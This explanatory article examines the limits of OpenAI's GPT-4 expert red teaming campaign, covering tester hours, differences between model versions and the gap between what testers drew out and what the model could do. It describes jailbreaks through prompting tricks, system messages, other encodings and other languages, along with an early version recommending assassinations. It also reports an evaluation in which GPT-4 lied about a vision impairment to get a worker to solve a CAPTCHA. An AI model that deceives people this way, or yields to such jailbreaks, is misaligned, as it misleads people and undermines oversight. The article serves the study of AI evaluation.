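# Methodological limits of the GPT-4 expert red teaming campaign

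## What was the GPT-4 expert red teaming campaign?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released on 14 March 2023. Over the seven months before the release, OpenAI gave more than 50 outside specialists in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity access to unfinished versions of the model and asked them to look for harmful abilities and flaws. The specialists tried to get its help with weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and crime, and they checked its answers for prejudice and invented facts. OpenAI called this open-ended testing expert red teaming. The main public account of the results is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its risks, testing and safeguards. OpenAI has edited the card since the launch, and the current text mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released later in 2023.

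A "red team" traditionally plays the attacker to find weaknesses in a plan or system. OpenAI used the term more loosely, explaining in a footnote that the work also included stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases where a model fails. The footnote added that OpenAI was moving to clearer vocabulary, partly to avoid giving false assurance.

Publishing this much about such tests was new at the time. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher on the evaluation of AI systems, said in an interview for *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) that he could not recall a developer devoting actual paragraphs to such tests on a concrete system. Later in 2023, OpenAI invited specialists to apply to a Red Teaming Network, and for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, it worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages.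 Although GPT-4 is long superseded, outsiders still test models before release and publish summaries of what they found, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

### From August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished its initial training, in which it learned from a vast body of text, in August 2022. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month, and it spent months afterwards adjusting the model to turn it into a product. Some safety testing had started even earlier, on previous checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training or later adjustment). OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.

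OpenAI approached researchers and industry professionals, mainly from 13 fields: fairness, alignment research, industry trust and safety, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education, and healthcare. It chose these fields partly because of risks already seen in earlier language models and partly because its users were showing interest in them. Chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks and alignment research bear most directly on dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could give substantial help in causing serious harm, whether or not the model normally refuses to use them. Most of the other fields have more to do with bias, error, or effects on work and schooling, so not all of the "more than 50 experts" were testing whether the model could help with a weapon.

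OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It guessed where the risk was highest, had people test there, then adjusted the guess and tested again as it added safeguards. Lama Ahmad led the programme, according to the contributor list in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

On 10 March 2023 OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the version of GPT-4 it was about to release, having already tested several similar versions. It announced the model four days later (Fortune, 2023). Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access immediately, and developers could join a waiting list. OpenAI's launch post said that it would keep updating the model behind the name "gpt-4", and that developers who wanted the original had to request "gpt-4-0314", which it promised to support until 14 June. Anyone comparing the campaign's findings with a later test of "GPT-4" therefore has to check which version the later testers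 used.

### Three versions of one model

The base model is the model produced by the first stage of training. It only predicts the next word of a text, so its response to a question may be far from what the user wanted. OpenAI said that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". The outside experts struggled to get useful responses from it, so OpenAI left it out of the system card's comparisons.

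GPT-4-early is the card's name for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. OpenAI often used this version to describe risks in the card because it showed what GPT-4 would do with few safeguards.

GPT-4-launch is the version OpenAI released to the public. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, human trainers write sample answers and rank the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. OpenAI also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric, rewarding the model under training for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. Some of the prompts in this training came from the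 red teamers, so their work helped change the model they were testing.

The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4, including GPT-4-early, and later to what OpenAI called "precursors to GPT-4-launch", which had safeguards still in development.

The technical report illustrates the difference between the versions with an expert's request for help making a dangerous chemical at home. The early model gave steps, which OpenAI blacked out in the report, while the 14 March version apologised and declined. OpenAI cited this as a case where the experts' findings had led it to collect extra training data.

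The model may still have had the ability when it refused. The base model and the fully adjusted model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model's abilities come mostly from the first stage of training. According to the system card's conclusion, fine-tuning changes behaviour, but the underlying capabilities, including dangerous ones, "remain latent". Testers therefore learn little about what GPT-4 can do from a version that declines to answer, though they need the version on sale to find out what the public will actually get from it.

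OpenAI also put image input and custom fine-tuning by customers outside the card's scope, and these limits would have remained with any choice of version.

### Probing and measuring

The experts' work was qualitative. They questioned the model, used their expertise to judge its answers, followed up on those that looked worrying and reported them to OpenAI. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* that Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, used prompts in English and Farsi to look for religious and gender bias. One of the security testers added GPT-4 to an ordinary phishing routine and had it draft emails aimed at a company's employees. Work like this produces transcripts, descriptions and expert opinion, but not an estimate of how often a problem occurs.

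OpenAI also measured how often the model produced content that its policy restricts, but it used automated evaluations for this rather than the expert red teaming. Its staff built evaluations for categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. They gave the model prompts designed to draw out such content, then used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human analysis to decide whether each answer broke the rules. The evaluations were meant to compare checkpoints quickly during training. The expert red teaming helped OpenAI decide which of them to build.

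The best-known safety figures from the launch come from this second kind of work. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed company policy 29 per cent more often on sensitive requests such as medical advice. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73 per cent of the time on a public set of text snippets that tend to provoke abusive continuations, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

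The 82 per cent figure is not the red team's result, though a reader could easily take it for that because it appears in the launch post two paragraphs after the 50 experts. It also does not measure dangerous capability. A model that could write out a synthesis route and a model that can't do any chemistry would get the same perfect mark if both refused.

### What OpenAI reported

The expert findings are of two kinds, and the difference between them matters in every later dispute about the campaign. An existence finding shows that a model did something at least once. One transcript is enough to establish it, provided that somebody competent has checked the content. A null finding reports that testers tried to get a model to do something and failed. Its value as evidence depends on who tried, for how long, with which version and with what tools, and readers can't infer any of this from the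 sentence that reports it.

The table lists OpenAI's main reported results in three areas. The entries on autonomous replication come from a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that OpenAI brought into the campaign. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help.

| Area | What OpenAI reported | Kind of finding |
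|---|---|---|
| Weapons | GPT-4 shortened testers' research time compared with search engines | Existence finding |
| Weapons | It re-engineered some publicly documented biochemical compounds, including harmful ones | Existence finding |
| Weapons | Testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances | Null finding |
| Cybersecurity | It explained some vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code | Existence finding |
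| Cybersecurity | Given background on a target, it drafted realistic phishing messages | Existence finding |
| Cybersecurity | It performed poorly at building exploits for the vulnerabilities testers had identified | Null finding |
| Autonomous replication | It got a freelance worker to solve an anti-robot puzzle, after falsely claiming a vision impairment | Existence finding |
| Autonomous replication | The versions that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources | Null finding |

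Some of these labels are a little generous. GPT-4 could have "performed poorly" at building exploits and still built some, and OpenAI did not report the number of attempts. Other statements in the card fit neither label. On weapons, for example, OpenAI wrote that answers were "often too vague to be usable" and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Both are claims about frequency, but the text gives no numbers to support them.

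Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and a member of the red team, told Murgia that GPT-4 had, at his prompting, come up with a potential chemical weapon, which Murgia described as an entirely new nerve agent. White had connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. His account need not contradict the null finding on new substances, because the model alone may well have failed where the model with tools succeeded. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described a tester who linked GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and found purchasable alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug. In that set-up, a separate program, not the language model, proposed the changes to the molecule. OpenAI added that the same procedure could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Someone who read only the weapons section would probably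 underrate what a chemist could do with GPT-4.

### What OpenAI claimed for the exercise

OpenAI wrote that the red teaming was "very useful for gaining insights into complex, novel models" but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", and called it just one of the mechanisms that informed its work. It warned that the examples in the system card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. It also noted that the weapons testers had assessed what the model could do but had not estimated how likely anyone was to use it for weapons.

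The card's wording is less consistent on autonomous replication. In the overview, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it. Some pages later, OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement about GPT-4-launch. The second statement is the one to rely on. ARC's evaluation team has since become METR, and under that name Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied the same ability again later that year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

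The disclaimer is also somewhat at odds with the campaign's stated purpose. In both the system card and the technical report, OpenAI said it had engaged the experts to understand "the extent of these risks". Open-ended probing is good at finding risks that nobody had thought to look for, but much worse at measuring their extent. OpenAI partly conceded this in the system card when it called for more robust evaluations and concrete measurements of how common such behaviour is across models.

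Five criticisms of the campaign's design affect how far its findings can be trusted. First, testers spent between 10 and 40 hours each, according to Murgia, and a determined attacker could spend far longer. Second, the experts tested GPT-4-early and earlier versions of GPT-4-launch, so their findings may not describe the version that OpenAI released. Third, elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, may have fallen well short of what GPT-4 could do. Fourth, uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve, can only be judged against what people manage without the model, and Gaulkin reported that there had been no rigorous comparison of GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. Finally, OpenAI, which was about to sell the model, decided how much of the testing to make public.

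## How much testing was done, and by whom?

The campaign lasted about six months, but Murgia reported that the outside experts each spent only 10 to 40 hours on it, an average of between about 25 minutes and an hour and a half a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* described GPT-4 as having undergone six months of testing. That is accurate for the length of the campaign, but a reader could easily take it to mean six months of work.

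### Adding up the hours

OpenAI did not report hours in the system card, so any total is an estimate. If 50 people each worked 10 to 40 hours, the total would be 500 to 2,000 hours, the upper end of which is about a year of full-time work for one person. Divided evenly among the 13 fields, that would be roughly 40 to 150 hours per field, or one to four weeks of full-time work for one person.

Several of the testers Murgia interviewed said OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester earned $1,000 to $4,000, and fifty testers would have cost OpenAI $50,000 to $200,000. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) reports that Andrew White, the chemist who got GPT-4 to suggest a nerve agent, was one of the paid testers.

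The estimate could be off in either direction. Murgia spoke to more than a dozen testers and did not explain how she arrived at a range for all of them. OpenAI wrote of "more than 50 experts" but thanked only 41 testers by name, and 41 people would lower the total to between 410 and 1,640 hours. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out OpenAI's own staff and probably most of the work by the Alignment Research Center. The even split between fields is almost certainly wrong too, because OpenAI aimed the testing at the areas it thought riskiest. Chemistry may have had several times as many hours as education, but OpenAI published neither hours nor headcounts by field.

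Two testers have said how long they spent testing, and their figures differ widely. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Gaulkin that she spent about 10 hours testing the model directly. OpenAI had asked her how GPT-4 might raise the risk of unintended conflict between countries. She looked at disinformation, hacking, and the poisoning of data to disrupt military systems. She thought the exercise was worthwhile but little more than exploratory, which seems fair given that she covered three large subjects in that time.

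Nathan Labenz reported testing GPT-4 for much longer. OpenAI gave Waymark, a company he co-founded that makes video advertisements with AI, a customer preview of the model in the late summer of 2022. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said that he put his other projects aside and tested the model full-time for two months. At 40 hours a week, that is about 350 hours, as much as 9 to 35 testers working Murgia's hours. Some of that testing came before he joined the red team. Even so, he was one of Murgia's interviewees, so her range can't be literally true of everyone she spoke to, and the estimate of 500 to 2,000 hours doesn't account for anyone who tested as much as he did.

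### What Labenz saw

Labenz later gave a fuller and less flattering account, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rebroadcast on its podcast in December 2023. He described a small group with low engagement. The participants were experts in their own subjects, he said, but few seemed practised at using language models, and OpenAI's staff offered little direction, support or coaching. When a version with safeguards arrived, he recalled only one sentence of guidance, about what it should refuse. For a while he wrote about half the posts in the group's Slack channel.

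If one person wrote half the posts, probably well under 50 testers were active that autumn. This doesn't necessarily mean that most of the experts were idle. OpenAI began recruiting only in August, so "more than 50" may be the total by March rather than the size of the group at any one time. Testers also filed reports outside the channel (Labenz mentions a set format for submitting examples), so someone who rarely posted could still have been testing.

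This is one man's recollection, told a year later, of roughly his first two months of access, and OpenAI had by then removed him from the programme. He acknowledged the limits of his account, calling what he had seen "a slice in time". He also said that OpenAI had turned out to be much more serious about safety than he had feared. It launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, whose safeguards were much harder to get around than the ones he had tested. He also learned that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had whole teams studying GPT-4. When he complained to OpenAI about how little it told its testers, OpenAI replied that it had learned from the first attempt and would do some things differently.

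His complaint about engagement is still believable, because people who give a project an hour a week do not post much. His own account is the only evidence for the complaint about guidance, and OpenAI may have guided later recruits better.

### What a tester can miss in ten hours

A new tester has to learn how to use the model before testing it well. If that takes five hours, someone with 10 hours has five left for useful testing, while someone with 40 has 35, which is seven times as much useful testing from four times the hours. The five hours are an assumption, but GPT-4-early had no chat interface, and most people in 2022 had never used anything like it. Labenz recalled one tester reporting no improvement over GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and he answered such reports by posting better ways to prompt the model.

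Long tasks use up the hours quickly. The version Labenz tested could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which he estimated was equal to 45 minutes of continuous talk. At that pace, a tester could fit about 13 full-length conversations into 10 hours, or about 53 into 40 hours. Connecting the model to outside sources, as White did, takes additional time because the tester has to build the connection before finding out whether it is useful.

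Following up leads also takes time. A worrying answer from GPT-4 might be a real hazard or an invention, and the tester has to check it against the literature before reporting it. A vague answer might mean that the model doesn't know or that the question was poor. Either way, the tester has to ask more questions. A tester who is running out of time has good reason to write up what already works and drop the rest. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the interviewer remarked that people were finding prompts that brought out entirely new capabilities months after a model's release. There were more of these people than red teamers, and they had more time.

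Short sessions can still be useful. Labenz found that the hard part was thinking of questions whose answers he could judge, so he replayed his own past visits to doctors, lawyers and a dentist. Toxicologists and nuclear engineers don't have this difficulty in their own fields, and an hour of their testing may reveal more about weapons than a week of Labenz's. Fifty people with different training will also find a wider range of problems than one person working fifty times as long. OpenAI told candidates for its Red Teaming Network that even five hours a year would be valuable.

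Limited testing mostly weakens the null findings. White's nerve agent is no less alarming if he found it in an afternoon. But OpenAI's report that testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances may be based on the equivalent of one person working for a few weeks, split among several testers.

### Rigour and repeated rounds

Murgia reported that many of the red team called OpenAI's safety assessment before the launch rigorous. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, praised OpenAI's work on removing overt toxicity. Sap, who is queer, had tried hard to get GPT-4 to talk him into conversion therapy, at times posing as someone religious or from the American South, but the model kept pushing back.

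OpenAI had paid most of these people, which is a reason for mild caution but not for dismissing them, since several criticised the model or the testing in the same article. The larger problem is the limited scope of their praise. Sap's example shows that training had changed the model's behaviour in an area he knew well, but it doesn't show whether anyone had searched long enough for dangerous chemistry. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the red team, told Murgia that much more robust safety evaluations were needed before AI could be released on the internet. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for harmful content, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it was very difficult to predict how people would use such models.

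A better defence of OpenAI is that it ran the testing in repeated rounds, so it could send later testers wherever earlier ones had found problems. The average per field may therefore understate the effort in the areas that looked worst. Kahn and other security testers also found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the period, which suggests OpenAI was acting on the reports.

More rounds of testing do not give testers more hours, however. Labenz saw three or four versions in two months. A tester who divided 10 hours among three versions would have had a little over three hours with each, and would have needed to repeat old tests on each new version as well as try new ones.

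### The April 2025 report

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, which *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised as a change from months to days. The model at issue was o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering. By then the GPT-4 campaign had become an example of better testing. One person involved in testing o3 complained that testing had been more thorough "when [the technology] was less important".

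The report also contained a claim about GPT-4 itself. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person familiar with the situation said that tests had revealed dangerous capabilities two months into the six months of testing. TechBriefly (2025) made the stronger claim that testers found concerning capabilities only after two months, and credited "sources" rather than one person. Both were relaying the same *Financial Times* article, so they count as a single piece of anonymously sourced evidence.

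This claim is still almost the only public evidence of when in the campaign testers made their discoveries. Neither outlet named the capabilities or the model version that showed them. Testers may have needed two months to learn what to try, the right specialist may have joined in the eighth week, or a stronger checkpoint may have arrived. These explanations have different lessons for anyone planning a campaign, but under all of them, a test lasting a few days would have missed something that the longer one caught. The claim doesn't show that six months was enough, because if dangerous capabilities were still appearing after two months, others might have appeared after eight months.

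OpenAI replied that it could finish its tests sooner because it had automated some of them. Automation does save time, since a program can try more prompts in a night than Kahn could in 10 hours. But someone has to decide beforehand what the program should test for, and OpenAI had recruited the experts partly to find problems its own staff had not thought of.

Deadlines still put pressure on testing in 2026. When two employees warned that security around OpenAI's model tests was inadequate, executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI has since arranged some much longer outside testing. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations to place assessors inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,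 by the blogger thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, is to send a team of six for four months to test whether models could covertly work against their developers. If the six work full-time, they will put in about 4,000 hours, twice the upper estimate for all the GPT-4 experts together. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees.

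### Who was missing

OpenAI chose testers for their research or professional experience with particular risks. It admitted in the system card that this favoured people with higher degrees or careers in industry, and that testers typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. It said the choice of testers had probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values, and had probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worry about. OpenAI said its definition of "expert" included relevant lived experience as well as formal knowledge, but the selection it described leaned heavily towards formal knowledge.

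Murgia's reporting supports this. The testers she met were academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, largely from the US and Europe. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. He noticed that the model at one point "acted like a white person talking to me" and that its answers about particular groups were prejudiced. Testers from Boston or London might well have missed this. Roya Pakzad found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, a difference that nobody working only in English could have found.

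The gap matters more for some risks than for others. A synthesis route is equally dangerous whoever asks for it, and Gaulkin reported that the testers included people with expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. But judging whether propaganda would persuade voters in Kenya takes someone who knows Kenyan politics. The gap also affects safeguards, because training a model to refuse a request in English does not guarantee that it will refuse the same request in Farsi. OpenAI acknowledged the need at the end of the card by encouraging developers to test their safeguards in multiple languages.

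The experts may also have lacked a criminal's instincts. "Maybe I'm just not malicious," Kahn said, explaining why GPT-4 had not frightened her. A professional fraudster might have asked different questions, though OpenAI would probably have struggled to recruit many.

OpenAI now considers regional political knowledge and languages spoken, as well as scientific fields, when it forms a red team. The GPT-4o testers, who together spoke 45 languages, were much better suited to catching the kind of fault Pakzad found.

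## Do findings on early versions apply to the released model?

OpenAI kept training GPT-4 while outside experts were testing it, so the released version differed from the ones they tested. Some of their findings probably still apply to it, but others may not, depending largely on whether the tester found an ability, a failure or a refusal.

### What changed between versions

The most visible change was in refusals. In the examples in OpenAI's system card, GPT-4-early helped with requests about laundering money and finding unlicensed guns, while GPT-4-launch declined them.

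The model's abilities also changed after its initial training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 30 per cent for an earlier version to about 60 per cent. The released model also had a longer context (the amount of text it can take in at once) than the versions the Alignment Research Center tested. Developers can also change what people can do with the model, without altering the model itself, by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a chemistry database.

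OpenAI did not state which version of GPT-4 most of the experts' findings were based on. It labeled the examples it printed. For instance, the chemistry-tools demonstration used GPT-4-early, and GPT-4-launch listed security flaws in a piece of code. But in the written findings on weapons, OpenAI referred only to "GPT-4" and "the model".

### Abilities found in early versions

If a chemist got GPT-4-early to re-engineer a harmful compound, GPT-4-launch could probably do it too. Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to the request, but doesn't obviously remove its knowledge of chemistry, which it also needs for harmless questions.

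GPT-4-launch's refusals also fail on some prompts, and OpenAI published examples that got harmful content out of the model. One of the most effective methods at the time, according to OpenAI, used the system message, which contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

Further training can weaken an ability, but a refusal isn't evidence that it has. A finding that GPT-4-early could do something is therefore best read as a warning about what someone could get from the released model if its safeguards failed. It doesn't show how hard the safeguards were to defeat, or whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught the person first.

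Findings about behaviour carry over less reliably to the released model. In the account that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, Nathan Labenz described posing as an anti-AI radical with the first version he tested. After a few rounds, the model recommended targeted assassination and named specific people. Compiling such a list takes no rare skill, but Labenz was chilled that the model went along with him, and OpenAI's later training aimed to stop that behaviour. Other behaviour varied between versions without anyone intending it. For example, OpenAI reported that "some versions" hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

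### Failures in early versions

A weaker version's failure on a test doesn't establish that a stronger version would also fail, though it might. OpenAI acknowledged that the released model had a longer context and, in some cases, better problem-solving than the versions that had failed the Alignment Research Center's tests for autonomous replication. It also acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited those versions.

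If the strongest version had failed with the same tools and prompts, the weaker ones would very probably have failed too, but a weaker version's failure is much less reliable evidence that a stronger one would fail. How close the tested version came to succeeding also matters, because a modest improvement makes much more difference to a model that nearly succeeded than to one that was nowhere near.

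The same problem affects the cybersecurity findings. GPT-4 could explain vulnerabilities only in source code that fit in its context window, so a version with a longer window could examine more code at once, even if it had learned nothing new about security.

The weapons findings may understate the risk from the released model. OpenAI counted factual errors among the weaknesses that could sabotage or delay someone building a weapon, and it noted that the model repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. TruthfulQA measures mistakes of this general kind, and OpenAI was training the model to make fewer of them. If that training also improved its answers on radioactivity, the released model would have given more reliable information to anyone who got past its refusals. OpenAI published nothing that settles whether this happened, but errors in an early version are a poor reason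 for confidence in a later one trained to be more accurate.

The null finding on new substances has a different weakness. OpenAI wrote only that testers could not "compel" the model to engineer them, which could describe either inability or refusal. If the testers were using GPT-4-early, the model probably lacked the ability, at least with their prompts and without extra tools, but a precursor with safeguards may have refused.

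Asking every version the same questions would have shown which abilities were improving. Labenz recalled that OpenAI told testers not to run benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers). He got around the rule by working through individual benchmark questions by hand. OpenAI could run such tests itself, but the testers had no systematic way to tell whether a failure from September was still worth reporting in November.

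### Refusals in early versions

Refusals are the findings least likely to carry over from one version to another. Labenz received a version with safeguards, labelled the "Safety" edition, which refused a direct question about killing as many people as possible, but a basic prompting trick restored the old behaviour within minutes. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff couldn't reproduce the problem and asked whether he was definitely using the new model. Labenz had plenty of screenshots but didn't explain the discrepancy. Readers of the system card are unlikely to be able to work out which version a tester was using, given that OpenAI's own staff had to ask.

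His results don't show that GPT-4-launch had weak refusals, since OpenAI had months left to improve them. Strong refusals in the autumn would have been equally poor evidence about the model released in March, because OpenAI was also training it to stop refusing harmless requests, which GPT-4-early sometimes refused.

Refusals can vary even within a single version. In a later addition to the card, OpenAI described cases where GPT-4 refused a request in plain English but accepted the same request in another encoding. It also acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and had not tested them robustly in other languages.

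### Leaving out the base model

OpenAI says it left the base model out of its comparisons because the experts struggled with it, so some of them must have tried it. The system card contains no findings from those attempts.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that models without later training are harder to use, less helpful, and generally don't show the full extent of what a model can do. They added that such models are non-standard, so giving testers access may take separate technical work.

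This is a reasonable defence. A toxicologist with 10 hours to spend will learn more from a model that answers questions than from one that may continue a question with more questions. Labenz described his first version as "purely helpful", trained to satisfy any request, and a model like that is close to ideal for finding dangerous capabilities.

Excluding the base model still made some failures harder to interpret. GPT-4-early had already learned to refuse some requests, including harmless ones, so when it failed at a task, it could have been refusing rather than unable. Comparing it with the base model would have helped to separate the two. The base model is also the natural starting point for anyone who stole GPT-4 and wanted to train it for their own purposes. Chemists and lawyers without practice struggled to prompt it, but someone used to working with base models might have got much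 further. OpenAI could have paired the experts with such a person, though that would have taken up more of the limited testing hours.

### Plug-ins and Bing

On 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT. These let the model browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, at first for a small group of users. OpenAI said it had red-teamed the plug-ins separately, but they still weakened some of the conclusions in the system card.

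Phishing is the clearest case. The experts had found that GPT-4 struggled to list targets and to include recent information in its messages, but wrote realistic messages when someone supplied the background, much of which a browser can provide. OpenAI had anticipated the general problem and warned in the system card that people seeking weapons might benefit from combining GPT-4 with internet browsing and open-source tools. It also argued that developers should test powerful systems in the setting where people will use them.

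Some members of the public were using a web-connected version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still preparing another for release. Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February, and on the day of the GPT-4 launch it confirmed that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 customised for search. The system card analyses GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, neither of which is the version Bing used.

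### The case for testing early

If the experts had seen only the finished model, their findings would have come too late to change it. OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-4-launch four days before the release, which left time to postpone the launch but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again.

Early findings influenced OpenAI's work. Ahmad and colleagues reported that red teamers discovered GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built further evaluations to study whether one model could encrypt or compress a text and another could recover it. Such a discovery is useful even if the version tested is never released.

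Ahmad and colleagues also conceded that early results can become obsolete once a developer improves the model or adds safeguards. In their comparison of the options, only a model already on the market fully represents the safeguards that users will encounter, including monitoring and enforcement. By then, it is too late for the developer to act on the findings before people use the model.

OpenAI was right to start early, but it should also have given outside testers the last version and had them repeat the tests behind the most important null findings. That would have taken far less work than repeating the whole campaign.

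### The checkpoint dispute of April 2025

The same argument appeared again in the *Financial Times* report of 11 April 2025 on OpenAI's shortened safety testing, which cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI then kept developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

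OpenAI had given a more detailed version of this answer in its system card for o1. The card's *Scope of testing* section lists two versions of the model, a near-final checkpoint and the one released on 5 December 2024. Between them, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formatting requests. It called these changes incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and concluded that its earlier "frontier testing results" still applied. It ran its safety evaluations on the December release.

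That division of labour is sensible. A developer should retest refusals because small amounts of training can change them a good deal, whereas dangerous capabilities are less likely to jump between two late checkpoints. But a shared base model is only limited evidence that two versions will perform alike. Experts could use GPT-4-early but struggled with the base model it was built on, and the main difference was training to follow instructions. OpenAI had also improved instruction following in o1, though that change was presumably much smaller, since the near-final checkpoint could already follow instructions well. A short repeat of the hardest tests would have checked this.

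OpenAI had already written that the released version of GPT-4 was better than the early versions in ways that mattered to the result of the replication tests. Calling the versions "nearly identical" would therefore not have justified applying that result to the released model.

### GPT-4o's four phases

OpenAI was much clearer about versions in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. Outside testers worked in four phases between early March and late June of that year, and OpenAI described the model used in each.

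| Phase | Testers | Version | Form of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safety measures | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Real-time conversations in the iPhone app |

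This design addresses much of the criticism of the GPT-4 campaign. Ten people looked for problems while OpenAI could still make substantial changes, and 65 tested a near-final version in the app that customers would use. A final candidate is a much better substitute for the released model than an unspecified precursor, though the two may still differ.

OpenAI also published scores for an early version of GPT-4o and the deployed one. The early version correctly refused 83 per cent of requests to identify a speaker by voice, and the deployed version refused 98 per cent. On requests the model should have answered, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, the share handled correctly rose from 70 to 83 per cent. Anyone who judged the deployed version by the early one would have expected it to comply with requests it should refuse about eight times as often as it did in OpenAI's test.

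Ahmad and colleagues later listed the model versions tested and the dates of testing among the details that developers might choose to disclose. The GPT-4o system card gives both for that model's red teaming campaign as a whole. It also notes that outside testing of the version for developers was still going on when OpenAI published the card.

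## Did the testers draw out what GPT-4 could do?

A language model may fail at a task when asked one way and succeed when asked another. So even if every expert had tested the final version of GPT-4, their null findings would be reliable only if they had also drawn out the model's abilities well. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got from the model and what they could have got with the best available methods. A wide gap can make a null finding almost worthless, though it does little to weaken an existence finding.

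### Six ways to get more out of a model

For a harmless task, such as finding the mistake in a program that adds up a shop's sales, a tester might start by pasting in the program and asking what is wrong with it. If the answer is useless, the tester can try several other things before concluding that the model can't do the task.

The easiest way to get a better diagnosis of a faulty program from the model is to improve the prompt. The tester can explain what the program should do, or tell the model to go through the code step by step before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. The next option is to include worked examples, each consisting of a faulty program and a correct diagnosis, so that the model continues the pattern. Repeated attempts can also help, because the model's answers vary. If the tester asks 20 times, three of the answers may contain the right diagnosis,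 though the tester still needs a way to recognise it.

With tools, the model can run a program and see any error message instead of guessing what would happen. Scaffolding lets the model continue over many steps by passing its commands to the computer, returning the results and prompting it for its next move. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Training it on a few hundred solved cases might teach it to use the tools properly or stop it refusing. Outsiders can fine-tune a model only if the developer allows it or they have its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves.

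The campaign used most of these methods somewhere, but OpenAI published too little about individual testers' work for readers to tell how many testers used each one.

| Method | Reported use in the GPT-4 campaign |
|---|---|
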